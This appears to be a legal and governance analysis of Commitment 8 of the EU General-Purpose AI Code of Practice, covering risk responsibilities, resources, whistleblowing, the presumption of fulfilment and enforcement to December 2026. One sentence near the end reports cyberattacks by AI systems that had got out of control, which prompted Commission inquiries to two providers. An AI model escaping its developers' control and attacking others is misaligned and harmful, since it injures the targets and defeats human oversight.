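The current rule is Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security Chapter, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, the nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the chapter, kept the March draft's three duties in their *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. These cover responsibilities, resources and risk culture, and each has its own Measure.

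### What Measure 8.1 requires

Under Measure 8.1, Signatories will define responsibilities for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". The Measure lists the same four responsibilities as the March draft: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Ownership includes managing the response to serious incidents.

Signatories will divide the four responsibilities among five levels, in a way that suits the company's governance structure and complexity. The levels are the management body in its supervisory function (or another suitable independent body), the management body in its executive function, operational teams and, "if available", internal assurance providers and external assurance providers.

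The binding part of the Measure does not require a Chief Risk Officer, a risk committee or an audit department. It also does not state that different people must hold the four responsibilities, or that whoever gives assurance must be independent of the managers whose work they check. A company with no auditors must still make someone responsible for assurance, but it could apparently choose one of its operational teams, whose assurance would be worth little.

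### Three definitions

As in March, the glossary treats "including" as marking a minimum, and the chairs extended each definition to grammatical variations of the term. The definition therefore covers "includes" in Measure 8.1, so a Signatory may add to the four responsibilities listed there but may not leave any out, such as assurance.

The final text defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a company cannot call an arrangement appropriate merely because it is cheap or customary. In the provision that lets companies fit the division of responsibilities to their own structure, the chairs replaced the March draft's "appropriate" with "suitable", which is undefined. They probably wanted to avoid the stricter term because a company's structure depends on much more than safety.

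The final text also improved the definition of "management body", which in the March version had not fitted supervisory boards. The term now means a corporate organ, appointed under national law, that has both an executive and a supervisory function. Different people within the body, or "distinct parts" of it, may perform these functions, so the definition covers companies with either one board or two.

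The chairs' examples of members of the management body in its executive function include a Head of Research and a vice president. In many one-board companies, people in these posts do not sit on the board, and it is doubtful whether they belong to an organ "appointed pursuant to national law". The examples make sense only if the term also covers senior executives outside the board, which is probably what the chairs meant.

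### The presumption of fulfilment

A Signatory that wants more certainty can adopt the arrangements listed in the second half of Measure 8.1. If it adopts all of them, "as appropriate for the systemic risks" of its models, it is presumed to have fulfilled the Measure. The final text extends the simpler options for SMEs to small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs), which are somewhat too large to count as SMEs.

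| Responsibility | Larger companies | SMEs and SMCs |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific committee of the management body in its supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | Mainly one member of the management body in its supervisory function |
| Ownership | Executives who run the activities that may create the risk, such as a Head of Research, with operational managers responsible for parts of it | Same as for larger companies |
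| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a Chief Risk Officer, who does not also run those activities | At least one executive with this task |
| Assurance | Someone such as a Head of Internal Audit, or a sub-committee, with support from internal audit or an equivalent and, as appropriate, from outside | The management body in its supervisory function periodically assesses the processes itself, for example by approving the Framework assessment |

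The list is now the only route to the presumption. In March a company could instead have taken an easier route, by following the Three Lines model or one of three other documents. Standards are now mentioned only in a recital, under which Signatories "may be able to rely on" international ones as far as they cover the chapter's provisions. The list itself became slightly looser. It now allows an outside council to be the overseer, and it no longer requires an audit function that is organisationally independent of the executives.

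The presumption also gives less certainty than a checklist would. One item on the list is that the company's internal assurance activities "are appropriate", which is close to what the company is trying to prove. The presumption covers only Measure 8.1, so a company that has filled every post on the list could still fall short on resources or culture, or under the AI Act itself.

### A lab outside the presumption

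Suppose a large AI lab's head of research runs model development and also monitors systemic risk. The full board oversees systemic risk and has no risk committee. The lab has a good internal audit department.

The lab fails two items on the list. First, it gives oversight to the whole board instead of a specific committee. The board does not qualify as one of the "independent bodies (such as councils or boards)" that the list also accepts, because the chairs offered these as an alternative to the management body, which includes the lab's board. Second, the lab breaks the rule that the monitoring executive "must not also be responsible" for research or product development. Since a Signatory has to meet all four items, the lab's good audit department does not make up for these failures.

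The lab has not necessarily broken Measure 8.1, because the list describes arrangements that are enough, and others may be enough too. The lab has a strong case on oversight, since the binding text names the management body in its supervisory function as one of the five levels and does not mention committees. The lab could argue that a small board gives the subject more attention when the whole board oversees it than when three members do. It could also remove the problem easily by giving the task to an existing audit committee.

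The lab's case on monitoring is much weaker. The lab could point out that the binding text does not forbid one person from holding two responsibilities, and that few other people understand its models well enough to monitor them. But in the chapter's recital on interpretation, Signatories accept that every Measure should be read in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Someone who monitors their own work under pressure to release a model does little for that purpose. The lab would do better to move the monitoring to a safety lead outside research, even one too junior to satisfy the list.

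The presumption might cover a start-up with the same head of research, because the option for SMEs and SMCs does not repeat the ban on combining the two jobs, and one board member is enough for oversight. This could matter, since a company with few staff can train a very capable model if it can afford the computing power.

### Resources

Measure 8.2 commits Signatories to ensuring that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to the people with responsibilities under Measure 8.1. The resources must be appropriate for the systemic risks and include staff, money, information and computing power, the same four kinds listed in the March draft. The final text drops the March draft's presumptions of fulfilment for this Measure and the next one.

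Measure 8.2 refers to "management bodies" without saying which function should do the overseeing. In a two-board company, the executives could therefore decide how much computing power the safety team gets and also oversee that decision. The supervisory board would still have its general responsibility for oversight, but the Measure does not guarantee that it sees the budget.

The chairs again set no amounts for the resources a company must allocate. They were more specific in an appendix on model evaluations, the tests that show what a model can do. Evaluation teams must have adequate staff, engineering support and computing budgets, and enough time to do the work properly. The chairs gave at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. The appendix gives the AI Office something definite to compare with what a company allocates to these teams.

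### Risk culture and whistleblowing

Measure 8.3 keeps the duty to promote a healthy risk culture. Those responsible for systemic risk should now take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The chairs dropped the March draft's warning against being risk-averse.

The final text then gives seven examples of indicators of a healthy culture. Five cover the same topics as the March examples: the tone set by leadership, open challenge, incentives, staff surveys and internal reporting channels. The other two are that the company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, and that it does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

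No Signatory has to satisfy any particular one of these. That is reasonable for surveys, but non-retaliation was a separate undertaking in the March draft, Commitment II.13. The final wording is more detailed. It covers dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and hostile work environments, and it protects anyone who learned the information they share through work for the company and has reasonable grounds to believe it. However, it has much less legal weight. A Signatory that dismissed an employee for writing to the AI Office would have broken Commitment II.13, whereas under the final text the AI Office would have to argue that the dismissal shows a failure to promote a healthy culture. That argument would be good, but the company could respond with its survey results and evidence that its reporting channels are well used.

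Recital (d) limits the effect of this change. In it, Signatories recognise that Measure 8.3 is "without prejudice" to their obligations under the EU Whistleblower Directive and the national laws that implement it. Those laws still protect workers where they apply, so the change matters most for workers they do not fully cover. The chairs had justified II.13 partly by the Directive's gaps for small providers, and the Code no longer contains a firm promise to workers at those providers.

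### The Framework and its yearly assessment

Measure 1.1 requires each Signatory to describe in its Framework how it has allocated responsibility for systemic risk. The Signatory must finalise the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. As in the March draft, it then gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. The required description is the main check on Measure 8.1, because having to write down who is responsible for what makes it harder to leave a responsibility unassigned.

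The Framework counts as "confirmed" only after someone in the company approves it. Under the glossary, the company's own governance procedures determine who that is, so the board need not be involved.

Under Measure 1.3, a Signatory assesses its Framework every 12 months from the release of a model, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework's adequacy or the Signatory's adherence to it. A serious incident or near miss may give it such grounds. The chairs brought back the assessment of adherence, which they had removed in March. The Signatory records each time it did not follow the Framework and why, and plans remedies if this might happen again.

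This makes the assessment more useful to a board, but Measure 1.3 has no general duty to give it to one, so the board of a large company may never see it. In all three drafts, the board or its equivalent would have received the assessments. The overseers now depend on Measure 8.1, which requires someone to assure them that the company's processes are adequate. That assurance may be a short opinion, whereas the assessment lists the actual failures. The gap looks accidental, because the list for the presumption gives approval of the Framework assessment as an example of what an SME's board might do.

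### The chairs' final statement

The chairs explained their changes to the rule in the December and March drafts, but the final text has no explanation next to Commitment 8. The chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the chapter published a closing statement, which is reproduced in full in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. In the statement, they wrote that the chapter had required "difficult trade-offs" and that they had faced "challenging legal constraints", but they did not mention Commitment 8 or give a reason for removing the standards route, turning non-retaliation into an example or no longer sending the assessment to the board.

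In the statement, which is mostly advice to the Commission, the chairs named whistleblower protection as a legal gap. They recommended a dedicated AI Office channel for anonymous reports, with the same rights for whistleblowers as national channels give. They evidently still thought the problem serious after moving it out of the Commitments. They may have moved it partly because of legal constraints, since the European Commission maintains that the Code cannot create duties beyond those in the Act. That would not fully explain the change, because in March the chairs had derived the same duty from the Act.

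The drafters also wrote that they had designed the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to apply the rules only to the most advanced ones. The arrangements described in Commitment 8, such as separate executives for research and for monitoring, a board committee and an audit department, are normal in a very large company but would be a heavy burden for a medium-sized one just above the SMC limit.

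The chairs also wrote two FAQs and an explainer on parts of the Code that many stakeholders had asked about. Zacherl (2025) published them with the final text on *Code of Practice*, an unofficial website by one of the vice-chairs.

### The position in December 2026

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so Commitment 8 covers it too. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign, so Meta must demonstrate compliance with the Act another way.

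For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office treated Signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models and require corrective measures, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These powers are for enforcing the Act, not the Code. But the European Commission has said it will focus on whether Signatories adhere to the Code, so a poor division of responsibilities could at least prompt questions.

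The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, as the chairs had recommended. In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies are Signatories, so each should have named someone to manage the response if such an attack counts as a serious incident.

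Companies can model their own Framework on the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR, an AI evaluation group, wrote from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer. Its part on risk responsibility has the same three headings as Commitment 8: defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. The public may learn less than the AI Office about who holds these responsibilities at a real company, because under Measure 10.2 Signatories publish only a summary of their Framework, and only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.
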